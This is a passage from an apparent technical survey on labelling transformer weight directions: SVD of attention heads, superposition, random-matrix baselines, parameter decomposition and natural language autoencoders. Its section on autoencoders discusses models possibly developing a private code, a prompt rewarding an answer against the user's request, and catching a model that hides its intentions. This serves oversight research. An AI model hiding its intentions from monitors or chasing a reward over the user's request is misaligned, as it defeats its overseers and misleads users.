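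This answer works better for the strong directions than for the weak ones. If 64 values fall exponentially from 10 to 0.6, each is about 4% smaller than the one before, so neighbours differ by about 0.4 at the top and by less than 0.03 at the bottom. Noise that barely rotated the first few directions could therefore completely scramble the last few.

Gentile and colleagues fine-tuned the value and output matrices of CLIP's last four layers on pictures of flowers, pets and birds. They matched the old writing directions with the closest new ones and found little change. But their similarity score gives more weight to pairs with large singular values, so even large changes in the weakest directions would barely affect it.

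### More features than directions

A matrix of rank $r$ has at most $r$ singular pairs with a strength above zero, and the directions on each side are perpendicular. But a model can represent more concepts than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap, which works well enough if only a few concepts are present at a time. Researchers call this "superposition", and they call the directions a model uses for its concepts "features".

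Take three features in a plane, 120 degrees apart: $w_1$ = (1, 0), $w_2$ = (−0.5, 0.87) and $w_3$ = (−0.5, −0.87). A matrix that reads each of them and writes it back with strength 1 is

$$w_1w_1^T + w_2w_2^T + w_3w_3^T = \begin{pmatrix} 1.5 & 0 \\ 0 & 1.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

The two singular values are equal, so any perpendicular pair of vectors is a valid answer, and nothing in the result identifies the three features.

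If the matrix gives the first feature a strength of 2, the singular values become 2.5 and 1.5, and SVD finds unique directions (up to sign). The top direction is exactly $w_1$. The other is (0, 1), which is not a feature but has a cosine similarity of 0.87 with $w_2$ and −0.87 with $w_3$. The tokens at one end of its list would probably fit $w_2$, and those at the other end $w_3$. A direction with two different themes, like "fire" and "ice", may therefore be two features that SVD had to combine.

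How common this is depends on how many features a model has, which nobody knows. A sparse autoencoder for GPT-2 small may list 24,576 features in a residual stream of 768 dimensions, but researchers choose that number. Millidge and Black accept that SVD can't recover every overlapping direction. They suggest that if a model places related concepts close together, a singular vector may capture something like their average. The label would then be too broad, which is a less serious error than being wrong.

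### Why singular vectors might match features

Given all this, it is surprising that singular vectors are ever meaningful. *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (Franco, Loughridge and Crovella, 2026) offers an explanation based on the query-key (QK) matrix $\Omega$, which determines where a head attends. To determine how much token $r$ attends to token $s$, the head computes the score $r^T\Omega s$. Both vectors in a singular pair therefore read from the stream, $u$ from the first token and $v$ from the second.

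They began with a toy model whose features they could observe directly. It had 20 features in 10 dimensions, and each token was a sum of randomly chosen features. The model had to learn a direction for each feature so that it could identify which features a token contained. Trained on this task alone, it arranged the features into ten pairs with opposite directions, spread evenly through the space.

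Franco and colleagues then added an attention head and trained it to attend whenever one feature was in the first token and another was in the second. The resulting QK matrix had a single large singular value, and its two singular vectors pointed along the two features. These features had also become perpendicular to all the others. In a larger version, with 100 features in 50 dimensions and 20 feature pairs for the head to detect, each feature pair had its own pair of singular vectors, and more important pairs had larger singular values.

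So SVD can still work under superposition, because training can separate the features that a particular head needs from other features. But a head with few dimensions may not have room to separate them all. When the head had only five dimensions and up to ten pairs to detect, the least important pairs all shared the weakest singular vector, though most of the other singular vectors still matched one feature each.

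Franco and colleagues also prove a theorem about a head that has one pair of features to detect. Let $x_1$ and $y_1$ be these features, and let the columns of $X$ and $Y$ be all the features that can appear in the first and second token. After training, the top singular vectors satisfy

$$u_1 \propto (XX^T)^{-1}x_1, \qquad v_1 \propto (YY^T)^{-1}y_1$$

They describe these vectors as the features after covariance whitening, a correction for overlap with other features. For example, suppose the only features are "fire", (1, 0), and "smoke", (0.6, 0.8). For a head that detects fire, the formula gives a vector along (0.8, −0.6). This vector is perpendicular to smoke, so the head does not respond to smoke, but the vector's cosine similarity to fire is only 0.8. A singular vector can thus be a perfect detector for a feature without pointing in the feature's direction. A label based on the nearest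 words would describe a vector that is part fire and part "not smoke".

Multiplying the singular vector by $XX^T$ recovers the feature, but this requires knowing all the other features. If the features are spread evenly in all directions, as the three features at 120 degrees are, $XX^T$ is a multiple of the identity matrix and the singular vector already lies along the feature.

When there are more features than dimensions, no matrix can in general give the wanted pair a score of 1 and every other pair a score of 0. Franco and colleagues therefore define their target as a compromise, the least-squares solution, which is already built from the whitened features. They prove that a head trained to reproduce the target's attention will arrive at the same matrix. The theorem assumes this target and does not address whether ordinary language-model training gives heads one like it.

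Features in real models are also far from evenly spread. Franco and colleagues measure unevenness with a number that is zero when the spread is perfectly even. Their guarantee of approximate alignment becomes empty when this number reaches about 0.11 for both sets of features. In GPT-2 small, they measured values between 10 and 55, depending on the layer, using sparse autoencoder features as a stand-in for the real ones.

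Features can still align with singular vectors outside the range of the theorem's guarantee. In a test that froze the toy model's features and distorted them by similar amounts, the average cosine similarity between a feature and its best-matching singular vector stayed above 0.75. However, the toy model has only ten dimensions, where even a random direction has a cosine similarity of about 0.6 with its best match among ten perpendicular vectors. The features of interest were also perpendicular before the distortion, which made alignment easier. Correcting for the overlap, as the theorem suggests, improved the match considerably.

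### What GPT-2 and Pythia show

Nobody can look up the true features of a language model, so Franco and colleagues test a consequence of alignment instead. SVD splits the attention score into one term per singular pair:

$$r^T\Omega s = \sum_k (r\cdot u_k)\,\sigma_k\,(v_k\cdot s)$$

If the singular vectors match features, and a head attends to a token because of one or two features, then only one or two terms of the attention score should be large. With badly chosen directions, the same score would be spread over many terms. The average score of the other tokens is subtracted first, because attention depends on how a token's score compares with theirs.

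They ran this test on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the model has to supply the other name. Earlier work had identified the heads that matter for this task. In Pythia-160M, a small language model with public snapshots from throughout its training, the scores of these heads were spread over many terms early in training and became more concentrated later. By the end, one to four singular pairs were typically enough to reach the full score. Most of the heads they tested in GPT-2 also needed only a few pairs.

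A matrix with a few very large singular values could trivially produce the same concentration. To rule this out, Franco and colleagues randomly rotated the singular vectors while keeping the singular values, and the concentration disappeared. The largest terms also often came from some of the smallest singular values. These results are good evidence that the singular directions of these heads have a special role in the computation, but weaker evidence that each direction stands for a concept a person would recognise. Some of the heads did not show strong concentration.

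These results concern QK matrices, whereas SITH and most of Millidge and Black's examples involve VO matrices. The argument about detecting a pair of features doesn't carry over directly to VO matrices, because later layers use their output in many ways. QK matrices have the best theoretical case for meaningful directions, but vocabulary labels have worked worst on them. Millidge and Black had much less success when they projected QK directions onto the vocabulary, and they suspect that these directions deal with grammar and position more than with meaning.

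### Random matrices as a control

To test whether labels reflect anything the model has learned, Millidge and Black applied the same method to matrices of random Gaussian numbers. The resulting token lists had no visible theme, so GPT-2's embeddings alone do not make every direction look meaningful.

The Gaussian control can't test whether the singular vectors are better than other directions in the head's own output space, because its directions come from the entire stream. A VO matrix in GPT-2 medium writes into only a 64-dimensional subspace of the 1,024-dimensional stream. If that whole subspace has to do with writing and the media, any direction within it might produce a coherent token list, not just the singular vectors. A better control would label random directions within the subspace, much as Franco and colleagues rotated the singular vectors of their QK matrices.

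Random-matrix theory provides a different control, based on the singular values. If the entries of a large $m$ by $n$ matrix are independent random numbers with mean zero and standard deviation $s$, and $m$ is no larger than $n$, the Marchenko–Pastur law predicts that nearly all the singular values will fall between

$$s\sqrt{n}\left(1-\sqrt{m/n}\right) \quad\text{and}\quad s\sqrt{n}\left(1+\sqrt{m/n}\right)$$

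For a 768 by 3,072 matrix with $s$ = 0.02, this range is 0.55 to 1.66. A singular value outside the range is a sign that training has changed the matrix in that direction.

*Small Singular Values Matter* (Staats, Thamm and Rosenow, 2024) compared this prediction with the weights of BERT, Pythia and Llama-3.1-8B. The query, key and value matrices had many singular values above the range. The reading vectors for these values tended to line up with the main directions of variation in the layer's inputs, much more than the vectors for values inside the range did. Some MLP matrices also had singular values below the range, and their vectors lined up with the inputs too. Removing these weak directions did more damage than removing some stronger ones. Researchers commonly label only the strongest directions, so they may miss some that the model uses. After fine-tuning, the weakest tenth of the directions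 can be the third most influential tenth, according to the paper's 2025 conference version.

The singular values of the attention-output matrices, which supply the second half of every VO matrix, stayed close to the prediction for random matrices. This is limited evidence against labels on writing directions, because rotating a matrix's singular vectors leaves its singular values unchanged, so a matrix with random-looking singular values can still have meaningful vectors. The comparison with data also used only the input-side vectors, so it does not show whether the output-side vectors align with anything in the residual stream.

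A direction can also be random and still matter to the model. Staats and colleagues trained a small image classifier whose first two layers stayed frozen at their random starting values, so the later layers were trained on the output of random weights. When they set most of the singular values in those two layers to zero, the classifier's accuracy fell to chance, while a fully trained classifier still had about 50% accuracy. The model relied on the frozen directions without having learned them, and a concept label for one of them would be hard to justify.

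### Labels for untrained models

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on the activity of Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of the same models with random weights. For 100 features per autoencoder, a language model wrote an explanation of each feature based on text that activated it. They scored each explanation by how well the same language model could use it to judge whether highlighted tokens in a passage activated the feature.

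The scores for trained and random weights overlapped in the largest model, but the random versions scored lower in the smallest. As another control, Heap and colleagues gave each token a new random embedding every time it occurred, and the scores fell to near chance.

This is probably because a random network still passes on information about which token it received. A feature that responds only to the word "whale" is easy to explain accurately, but a model can have such a feature without any training. In trained models, though, features in later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens, while in random models they mostly still responded to one or a few. Labels can therefore score highly even when they cover only the simplest things a network does.

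This study tested features found in a model's activity, not weight directions. A plain vocabulary projection avoids the specific problem because it doesn't require running the model. ROTATE's descriptions only partly avoid it, because the language model that writes them also receives passages that activate the channel.

Another reason ROTATE needs a random control is that its search may find a channel where there is no concept. Suppose a model has a stream of 4,096 dimensions and a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens whose embeddings have equal lengths and random directions. Turning a random vector 30 degrees towards one of the embeddings would put that token's score about 32 standard deviations above the mean and raise the kurtosis from about 0 to 8. With ROTATE's best setting, the higher kurtosis would lower the loss by 0.67, while the penalty for turning would be only 0.13. Real embeddings are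 not randomly scattered, so this calculation is only a rough guide, but it suggests that a peaked channel is weak evidence that the original neuron contained the concept.

### Bilinear layers

Another option is to build the model so that its weights split more naturally. In the gated neurons described earlier, the nonlinear function $\sigma$ prevents an exact decomposition of the layer. A bilinear MLP leaves it out, so that each neuron adds

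$$(w_{gate}\cdot x)\,(w_{in}\cdot x)\,w_{out}$$

To find out what makes the layer write along some direction $a$, one can add up the contributions of all its neurons. The total has the form $x^TBx$, where $B$ is a symmetric matrix that depends only on the weights and on $a$. Such a matrix always splits into perpendicular eigenvectors $q_i$ with strengths $\lambda_i$:

$$x^TBx = \sum_i \lambda_i\,(q_i\cdot x)^2$$

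This is exact for every input to the layer. For instance, a neuron with $w_{gate}$ = (1, 1) and $w_{in}$ = (1, −1) computes $(x_1+x_2)(x_1-x_2) = x_1^2 - x_2^2$. Its eigenvectors are the two axes, with strengths 1 and −1, although neither $w_{gate}$ nor $w_{in}$ lies along an axis.

Because of the square, $q$ and $-q$ have the same effect on the output. It doesn't matter which one the software returns, but a label that names only one end will miss half the inputs that trigger the response. Eigenvectors with nearly equal strengths are still poorly determined. Superposition is less of a limit, because each choice of $a$ gives a new set of eigenvectors, and the sets together can contain more directions than the stream has dimensions. The drawback is that the model must be trained with bilinear layers. Most existing language models have a nonlinear function at this point, so the decomposition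 isn't exact for them.

### Choosing directions by their effect

Parameter decomposition chooses directions by how much the model's output depends on them, whereas SVD chooses them from the geometry of a single matrix. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) introduced the idea in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, looking for components that add up to the model's weights and are as simple as possible, with most of them not needed for any given input. Their method needed too much compute and was too sensitive to its settings for anything but toy models. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) made it more practical, partly by using rank-one components, each with one reading and one writing vector, like a term of an SVD.

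The 2026 version by Bushnaq and colleagues, called VPD, works as follows:

1. Write each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one parts, which can overlap and can outnumber the matrix's rank.
2. Train a second network to predict how important each part is for each token, on a scale from 0 to 1.
3. Weaken the unimportant parts, both at random and in whatever combination does the most damage, and penalise any change in the model's output.
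4. Penalise high importance as well, so that the model needs as few parts as possible for each token.

The third step makes this much stricter than SVD. A part counts as unimportant only if removing it does no harm, whichever other unimportant parts are removed with it, so two parts that only cancel each other don't count as unimportant.

Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They allowed 38,912 parts, but the method used only about 10,000, and about 205 of these mattered for a typical token. SVD would split the same 24 matrices into as many as 18,432 terms, the limit set by their rank. VPD could have exceeded that limit but needed fewer parts in total. Many of VPD's parts had clear roles. For example, one part of a key matrix responded to the word "it".

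The decomposition is far from perfect. When Bushnaq and colleagues kept only the parts rated as having any importance, the model did about as well as it had after 12% of its training. Weakening the supposedly unimportant parts also sometimes did damage. An adversary searching for the most damaging combination changed the output moderately when given 20 steps and about 30 times as much when given 160, as measured by KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of predictions differ. Finding the parts also requires running the model on a large body of text, so labels for them would not be data-free.

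A more recent method, PD Transcoder, extends parameter decomposition to models with up to 8 billion parameters. In *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026), it scores higher than an adapted form of VPD on GPT-2, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-3-8B.

VPD also raises a doubt about decomposing each attention head separately, as SITH does. In the second layer of their model, Bushnaq and colleagues found one query part and one key part that together made tokens attend to the tokens just before them. Both parts had substantial weight in several of the layer's six heads. Removing their interaction destroyed this behaviour in every head where it had been at least moderately strong. SVD on each head separately would have split this mechanism into several pieces, each with its own label.

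## Measuring how well a label reconstructs its direction

One way to test a label is to convert its words into a vector and measure how close that vector is to the original direction. The test takes little compute, needs no images or text, and gives every label a score. But the score also depends on how the words are converted and on how easily the same software could fit a direction with no meaning.

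### Cosine and squared error

For two vectors of length one, cosine similarity is simply their dot product. Another common measure is the squared error, which is the squared length of the difference between them. Multiplying it out shows that the two measures carry the same information:

$$\|a-b\|^2 = \|a\|^2 + \|b\|^2 - 2\,a\cdot b = 2 - 2\cos(a,b)$$

A perfect match has a cosine of 1 and an error of 0. Perpendicular vectors have a cosine of 0 and an error of 2.

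Suppose a direction represents "red apple" and equals (0.8, 0.6), while the embedding of "apple" is (1, 0) and that of "red" is (0, 1). The label "apple" gives a cosine of 0.8 and an error of 0.4. Adding "red" and weighting "apple" by 0.8 and "red" by 0.6 reconstructs the direction exactly, so the cosine rises to 1 and the error falls to 0. The exact weights hardly matter here, since equal weights would still give a cosine of 0.99.

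Cosines between 0 and 1 are easy to misjudge, so it helps to see what they mean in other terms:

| Cosine | Angle | Squared error | Share missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 18° | 0.10 | 10% |
| 0.87 | 30° | 0.26 | 24% |
| 0.70 | 46° | 0.60 | 51% |
| 0.50 | 60° | 1.00 | 75% |
| 0.20 | 78° | 1.60 | 96% |

The last column, one minus the squared cosine, is the share of the direction's squared length that the reconstruction misses even after the best possible rescaling. At a cosine of 0.7, that share is about half. A cosine of 0.7 is still far higher than chance, since two random vectors in a 1,024-dimensional stream typically have a cosine within about 0.03 of zero.

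### SITH's route back to the residual stream

SITH chooses its concepts in the space that CLIP's images and texts share, but the singular vector belongs to the residual stream. To compare the two, Gentile and colleagues send the label back the way the vector came:

1. Add up the label's concept embeddings, using the label's weights, and rescale the sum to length one.
2. Add the mean image embedding, which the method subtracted on the way out, and rescale again.
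3. Multiply by the pseudo-inverse of the projection $W_p$, which carries the result back to the stream.
4. Rescale once more and take the cosine similarity with the original singular vector.

The second step does not exactly undo the subtraction, because the method rescales the vector after subtracting the mean and never restores its original length. The resulting error is probably small. For a vector perpendicular to a mean embedding of length 0.6, this step would lower a perfect label's cosine by only about 0.005.

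Every reconstruction contains the mean, which is not part of the label. A singular vector that happened to point along the mean would therefore score fairly well with almost any words. Comparing a label's score with the score of the mean alone would show how much of the label's fidelity comes from its words.

The reconstruction also skips a step. Before it was labelled, the singular vector went through CLIP's final layer normalisation, which multiplies each coordinate by a learned weight. Gentile and colleagues tried to invert this step but got worse results, probably because dividing by a small weight magnifies any error in the label, so they left the inversion out. Leaving it out also distorts the reconstruction. If the weights for two coordinates were 1 and 2, normalisation would turn (0.6, 0.8) into (0.6, 1.6), and even a perfect copy of the second vector has a cosine of only 0.96 with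 the original.

### The ceiling on the score

The third step matters most. In this CLIP model the stream has 1,024 dimensions and the shared space has 768, so $W_p$ discards part of every vector, and no inverse can restore it. The pseudo-inverse sets that part to zero. Suppose $W_p$ kept only the first of two coordinates. It would map (0.6, 0.8) to 0.6, and the pseudo-inverse would map that back to (0.6, 0), whose cosine with the original is 0.6 however good the label is.

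In general, let $P$ be the operation that keeps the part of a stream vector that $W_p$ passes on. Every reconstruction $y$ lies within that part of the stream, so for a singular vector $v$ of length one,

$$\cos(v,y) = \frac{Pv\cdot y}{\|y\|} \le \|Pv\|$$

The best possible score is therefore the length of the part of $v$ that survives the projection. A random direction spreads its squared length evenly over all dimensions, on average, which gives

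$$\|Pv\| \approx \sqrt{768/1024} \approx 0.87$$

With this many dimensions, nearly all random directions have a ceiling between 0.84 and 0.89. A score of 0.6 under such a ceiling corresponds to about 0.69 in the part of the stream that words can reach.

Real singular vectors aren't random, so their ceilings may differ. In the last layer, training may push heads to write in directions that $W_p$ preserves, because anything it discards can affect the output only through that layer's MLP and the final normalisation. Dividing each singular vector's score by $\|Pv\|$, which is easy to compute, would separate what the words fail to capture from what the projection discards.

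### What SITH's scores look like

Gentile and colleagues report fidelity only in plots. The vertical scale runs from 0.1 to 0.7 for single layers and 0.1 to 0.6 for averages over the last four layers. So even with 50 concepts per label, the average cosine is at most around 0.7, which leaves at least about half of the direction's squared length unexplained.

If the weights that the paper prints with each label are the raw coefficients of the fit, their sum is an upper limit on the label's cosine in the shared space, as with the "red" direction earlier. The table gives this limit for the four labels in the paper's main text. The last column estimates the cosine itself, assuming that the phrases in a label have an average similarity of 0.5 to each other.

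| Theme | Layer, head | Upper limit | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| red | 23, 8 | 0.91 | 0.71 |
| winter | 22, 7 | 0.84 | 0.65 |
| Californian coast | 21, 11 | 0.49 | 0.38 |
| two of something | 20, 4 | 0.94 | 0.73 |

The coast label consists of "ocean beach", "surf culture", "sandiego", "catalina island" and "southern california". It is very coherent, but it accounts for at most a quarter of the direction's squared length. A reader who saw only the words would have no reason to trust this label less than the others.

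How well a label reconstructs its direction depends heavily on how its concepts are selected. Top-k selection, which takes the concepts nearest to the vector, gave coherent labels but poor reconstructions. Going from 5 to 50 concepts barely improved them, because the added concepts were near-synonyms that covered the same narrow part of the vector. Plain matching pursuit gave the closest reconstructions, but its labels were often disjointed even with five concepts. COMP, which gives related concepts a bonus, was a compromise between the two. Whether its balance is the best one depends on how much fidelity a reader would give up for a more coherent label, so Gentile and colleagues can't show from their plots that it is optimal, as they claim.

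When a direction mixes unrelated features, a coherent label has to omit some of them, and a low cosine is the only sign that the label is incomplete. This is a good reason to print the cosine next to every label, not just the average for a layer.

None of the methods reconstructed every vector perfectly, even with 50 concepts. Gentile and colleagues suggest that some singular vectors also contain noise or other information that words cannot express, and they note that CLIP's classification accuracy barely drops when the reconstructions replace the originals. They may be right, but the discarded dimensions and skipped normalisation would also lower the scores, even for a direction that represented exactly one concept.

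### Earlier layers and reading directions

Fidelity and coherence both rise steadily from layer 20 to layer 23, the last. Gentile and colleagues attribute the lower scores in earlier layers to ConceptNet's shortage of words for simple visual features and to the use of $W_p$ on vectors from those layers, which probably adds further error when mapping back to the stream.

The explanation based on $W_p$ needs care because translation errors can cancel. Suppose layer 20 used a certain direction for "round", but later layers converted it to a different direction, and in the final layer the original direction means "red". SITH would apply the final projection, find "red" and map it back by the same route to the original direction. The cosine could be close to 1 even though the label was wrong. A mistranslation lowers the score only if it puts the vector in a region that the concepts cover badly.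 So although low scores in early layers are a warning sign, high scores there wouldn't show that the translation was right.

In the last layer, reading directions had slightly lower fidelity than writing directions, though the three selection methods ranked in the same order. Gentile and colleagues attribute the gap to distance from the output, because a head reads what the previous layer left in the stream but writes something closer to the final representation. The ceiling could also contribute if writing directions in the last layer lie more within the dimensions that $W_p$ keeps. Measuring $\|Pv\|$ for both sets would test this.

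### Round trips in language models

Millidge and Black ran a similar test on GPT-2. They wanted to search for singular vectors by typing in a few words, so they needed to turn tokens into a vector. To check the conversion, they took a singular vector's top tokens and converted them back. The result had a cosine similarity of only about 0.5 with the original vector, and they did not know why. The pseudo-inverse of the output embedding worked significantly better for this conversion than the ordinary input embedding.

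This may be partly because a short token list contains little of the vector. GPT-2 medium has 1,024 dimensions and about 50,000 tokens. If the token embeddings were spread evenly, the sum of the embeddings of the 15 best-matching tokens for a random direction would have a cosine of about 0.41 with that direction. Real embeddings aren't evenly spread, so this is only a rough comparison, but 0.5 looks much less impressive next to 0.41 than next to zero.

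Avrahamy and colleagues report far higher numbers for ROTATE, with a cosine above 0.95 between a neuron's weight vector and the reconstruction from its 50 vocabulary channels. But the channels are themselves vectors. The test never turns words back into a vector, so it can't show that the token lists or the written descriptions capture the neuron.

It is also a test that the method could hardly fail, since the search penalises channels for pointing away from the neuron. One of the paper's control experiments gives an idea of how close a single channel is. When Avrahamy and colleagues ran the search 20 times without masking, and so kept finding much the same channel, the cosine stayed at 0.42. Now take $K$ vectors that each have a cosine of $c$ with the neuron and otherwise point in random directions. Their sum has a cosine with the neuron of

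$$\frac{c\sqrt{K}}{\sqrt{Kc^2 + 1 - c^2}}$$

because the parts along the neuron add up while the random parts mostly cancel. With $c$ = 0.42, this is 0.90 for 20 vectors and 0.96 for 50. Avrahamy and colleagues measured 0.88 for 20 masked rounds and above 0.95 for 50. Meaningless vectors at the same distance from the neuron would thus have done about as well. The evidence that channels describe the neuron has to come from their effects in the running model.

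### The missing control

A reconstruction score needs a baseline because the software searches for the words that fit. Two unrelated vectors have a cosine near zero, but the best of a million unrelated vectors does not. If $N$ concepts were spread evenly in $d$ dimensions, the closest one to a random direction would have a cosine of roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\ln N}{d}}$$

For ConceptNet's 1.35 million entries in 768 dimensions, this gives 0.19, and a more exact calculation gives 0.18. A pool of 3,498 descriptions, the size of TextSpan's, would reach about 0.13 by chance, so some of ConceptNet's advantage may come from its size alone.

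Chance matches add up quickly as the label gets longer. A concept with a cosine of 0.18 removes about 3% of a random direction's squared length, and the next one removes nearly 3% of what remains. Five concepts would explain about 14% of the squared length, for a cosine of about 0.37, and fifty would explain roughly three quarters, for a cosine of about 0.86. The ceiling of 0.87 on the way back to the stream lowers that to about 0.74, which is still near the top of the scale on which Gentile and colleagues plot their results. In this idealised pool, a label of 50 concepts would be no evidence that a direction meant something.

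Real concept embeddings cluster, which changes the scores in ways that are hard to predict. Suppose all the concepts lay within 200 of the 768 dimensions. A random direction in the whole space would then score at most about 0.51, however many concepts its label had. A random direction inside those 200 dimensions would score about 0.34 with a single concept. The true baseline therefore has to be measured, and it depends on which random directions are used.

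Gentile and colleagues compare selection methods, pools and layers, but give no fidelity score for random directions. Millidge and Black labelled random matrices, but checked only whether the token lists had a theme. ROTATE has a random baseline, but uses it in a test of behaviour.

Comparing the fidelity scores of a head's directions with those of random directions from the whole stream would show whether the head's directions are easier to rebuild from words. As with GPT-2's token lists, a stricter control would use random directions from the 64-dimensional space that the head writes into.

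### Why a close reconstruction can still mislead

Even a score well above chance doesn't show that the label has the right words, because different sets of concepts can rebuild the same vector. Suppose a direction stands for "sunset" and equals (1, 0), and the pool has no such word. These pairs, with invented embeddings, both rebuild it perfectly when their two concepts have equal weights:

- "orange sky" (0.8, 0.6) and "evening" (0.8, −0.6)
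- "campfire" (0.6, 0.8) and "beach" (0.6, −0.8)

A reader would get the right idea from the first pair but would think of a party from the second. SITH would select the first pair, because matching pursuit begins with the concept closest to the target. But if the pool lacked "orange sky" and "evening", SITH would return the second pair with the same perfect cosine.

A standard result in sparse coding says when an exact label must be the only one of its length or shorter. Let $\mu$ be the largest similarity, positive or negative, between any two concepts in the pool. A label that rebuilds the vector exactly from $K$ concepts is unique if

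$$K < \frac{1}{2}\left(1+\frac{1}{\mu}\right)$$

To guarantee that a five-concept label is unique, every pair of entries in the pool must have a similarity below 0.11. SpLiCE's pool allows similarities up to 0.9, which guarantees uniqueness only for single-concept labels, and ConceptNet includes even closer synonyms. The condition is stricter than necessary, so a particular label with several concepts may still be unique, but these pools don't guarantee it.

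This substitution usually does little harm, since "scarlet" and "crimson" give a reader the same idea. It is worse when a concept is missing and its nearest neighbour means something else. Suppose a direction stands for "blood", but the pool excludes that word as unsafe and the closest remaining phrase is "tomato sauce". That label could have a cosine similarity of 0.8, the same as "apple" had for the red apple, even though "tomato sauce" is false and "apple" was only incomplete.

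One way to find out how often this happens is to decompose vectors whose meaning is known. For an editing experiment, Gentile and colleagues ran COMP on the text embeddings of class names, after removing those names from the pool so that the method would return attributes such as colours and habitats. A test could use the same procedure to encode phrases such as "red apple", delete each phrase from the pool and count how often the label contains both words. This would check the choice of words separately from the harder problem of translating weights.

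### Rebuilding an activation from sentences

A list of concepts can't express much about how they relate to each other. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) replaces the list with ordinary text. The method, developed at Anthropic, is the most ambitious use so far of reconstruction to test explanations. It explains activations, the vectors in the residual stream while the model processes a particular text, rather than weight directions.

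A natural language autoencoder consists of two adapted copies of the model under study. The first, the verbaliser, receives an activation in place of a word's embedding and writes a short description. The second, the reconstructor, reads only the description and produces a vector. Training rewards the verbaliser for descriptions from which the reconstructor can recover the original activation $h$. The measure of success is the fraction of variance explained:

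$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\text{mean of } \|h-\hat h\|^2}{\text{mean of } \|h-\bar h\|^2}$$

Here $\hat h$ is the reconstruction and $\bar h$ is the average activation. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and always guessing the average scores 0, which gives this measure a simple baseline that SITH's cosine lacks. If the average activation were zero, an FVE of 0.7 would correspond to a cosine of about 0.84.

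The untrained copies produced nonsense, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of the input text. This brought the FVE to between 0.3 and 0.4. Reinforcement learning then raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8 for three Claude models. During this stage, a penalty kept the verbaliser's writing close to its earlier style.

Such a pair of models could in principle develop a private code. To test for this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reordered the descriptions, paraphrased them and translated them into French. The FVE fell only slightly, so the reconstructor seems to rely mostly on the text's ordinary meaning.

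The descriptions still contained many false statements about the input, and their rate stayed roughly constant during training. For example, a description might name a particular Korean king when the text was about Korean historical records and never mentioned him. Deleting true statements damaged the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was noisy. False statements helped the reconstruction more when they were on a related subject. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that the reconstructor is only a weak check on any single statement.

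An experiment on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, shows how weak the check can be. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* compares an autoencoder trained in the usual way with one whose starting summaries came from Claude, which was told to make every statement false. After the first stage of training, the FVE was 0.61 for the normal version and 0.33 for the one started on false summaries. After reinforcement learning, the figures were 0.70 and 0.68. A language model then judged the statements in the descriptions against the input text and rated 7.6% of the normal version's statements as accurate, compared with 0.7% of the other's.

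Training for reconstruction also made the normal version less accurate than it was before reinforcement learning, when 21% of its statements were accurate. These rates are far below that of the Claude Opus 4.6 autoencoder, which was accurate in 64% of its statements about a text's theme despite a lower FVE of 0.61. The Qwen experiment used a small model and only 20,000 documents, so the exact figures may not carry over. But the comparison between its two versions is still hard to dismiss, because their accuracy differed about tenfold while their reconstruction was nearly the same.

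A few accurate details probably account for most of the FVE. Even the deliberately false summaries nearly always quoted the text's last word correctly. Another version, trained on only the final paragraph of each normal summary, which describes the last token, still reached an FVE of 0.67.

### Identifying without explaining

Šekrst and Geld (2026) build a general argument on this weakness in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, where they distinguish between picking out a state and saying what it does. They imagine a two-part description of a state. The first part links the state to apologetic words such as "sorry", and the second says its purpose is to make bad news sound gentler. If the first part already gives the reconstructor everything it needs, deleting the second would leave the score unchanged. Replacing the second part with a false purpose, such as estimating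 the reader's social class, would change the score only as far as the new wording moved the reconstructed vector.

On this view, the score depends on how close the wording brings the reconstructor to the right vector, and truth matters only because true statements tend to bring it closer. Šekrst and Geld cite the deletion experiment as support, since false statements on a related subject helped more than unrelated ones. They also point out that all the deleted statements were about the input text. No one tested statements about what the model was doing with that text, which matter most for catching a model that hides its intentions.

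The wording of a description can affect what the model does. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 to complete a couplet that it would normally end with "rabbit". They changed the rabbit references in the description of the model's activation to mouse references, reconstructed a vector from each version, and added the difference between the two vectors to the activation. The model switched to the new rhyme about half the time. In another case, the user asked for an odd number, but the prompt indicated that even numbers would earn a reward. Changing "rewarded" to "penalised" in the description, without mentioning odd numbers in the edit, made the model much more likely to give an odd number.

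Šekrst and Geld accept these results but attribute them to the intervention. Editing the word made the reconstructor produce a different vector, and the model's subsequent behavior showed what that vector did. A misleading word that produced the same vector would have had the same reconstruction score. This seems right, and it is close to the position of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who treat the descriptions as hypotheses and back up their case studies with other methods. The remaining disagreement is mostly about cases where no other method is available. For those, Šekrst and Geld suggest testing a sample of the descriptions by editing one clause at a time. If the reconstruction doesn't change, the score is no evidence for that clause. If it does, one can steer the model with the difference between the two reconstructions and see whether it behaves as the clause implies.

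All of this evidence concerns activations, and its problems only partly apply to SITH. The verbaliser and the reconstructor train together, so the meaning of their words can drift towards whatever helps reconstruction. SITH takes its embeddings from CLIP's text encoder, which learned from captions rather than from rebuilding singular vectors, so "red" keeps the meaning it has for CLIP. But the distinction between identifying a state and explaining it also applies to weight directions. When SITH labels a writing direction "red", the cosine measures how well "red" identifies the vector. It doesn't measure whether the head adds that vector to the stream, which we know from the way SVD splits the matrix, and it would be the same if the head read along the direction instead.

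## Testing whether a label predicts behaviour on real inputs

Reconstruction compares a label only with the weights. The next step is to run the model and see whether its components behave as their labels imply. If a neuron's label is "legal clauses", for example, the neuron should respond more strongly to contracts than to recipes.

Researchers can test a label by collecting inputs that match it and seeing whether the component responds, or by collecting inputs that activate the component and seeing whether the label fits them. Either test alone can accept a wrong label. If a neuron responds to all pets, the label "dog" passes the first test because dogs activate the neuron, and the label "animal" passes the second because everything that activates the neuron is an animal.

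### Simulating a neuron

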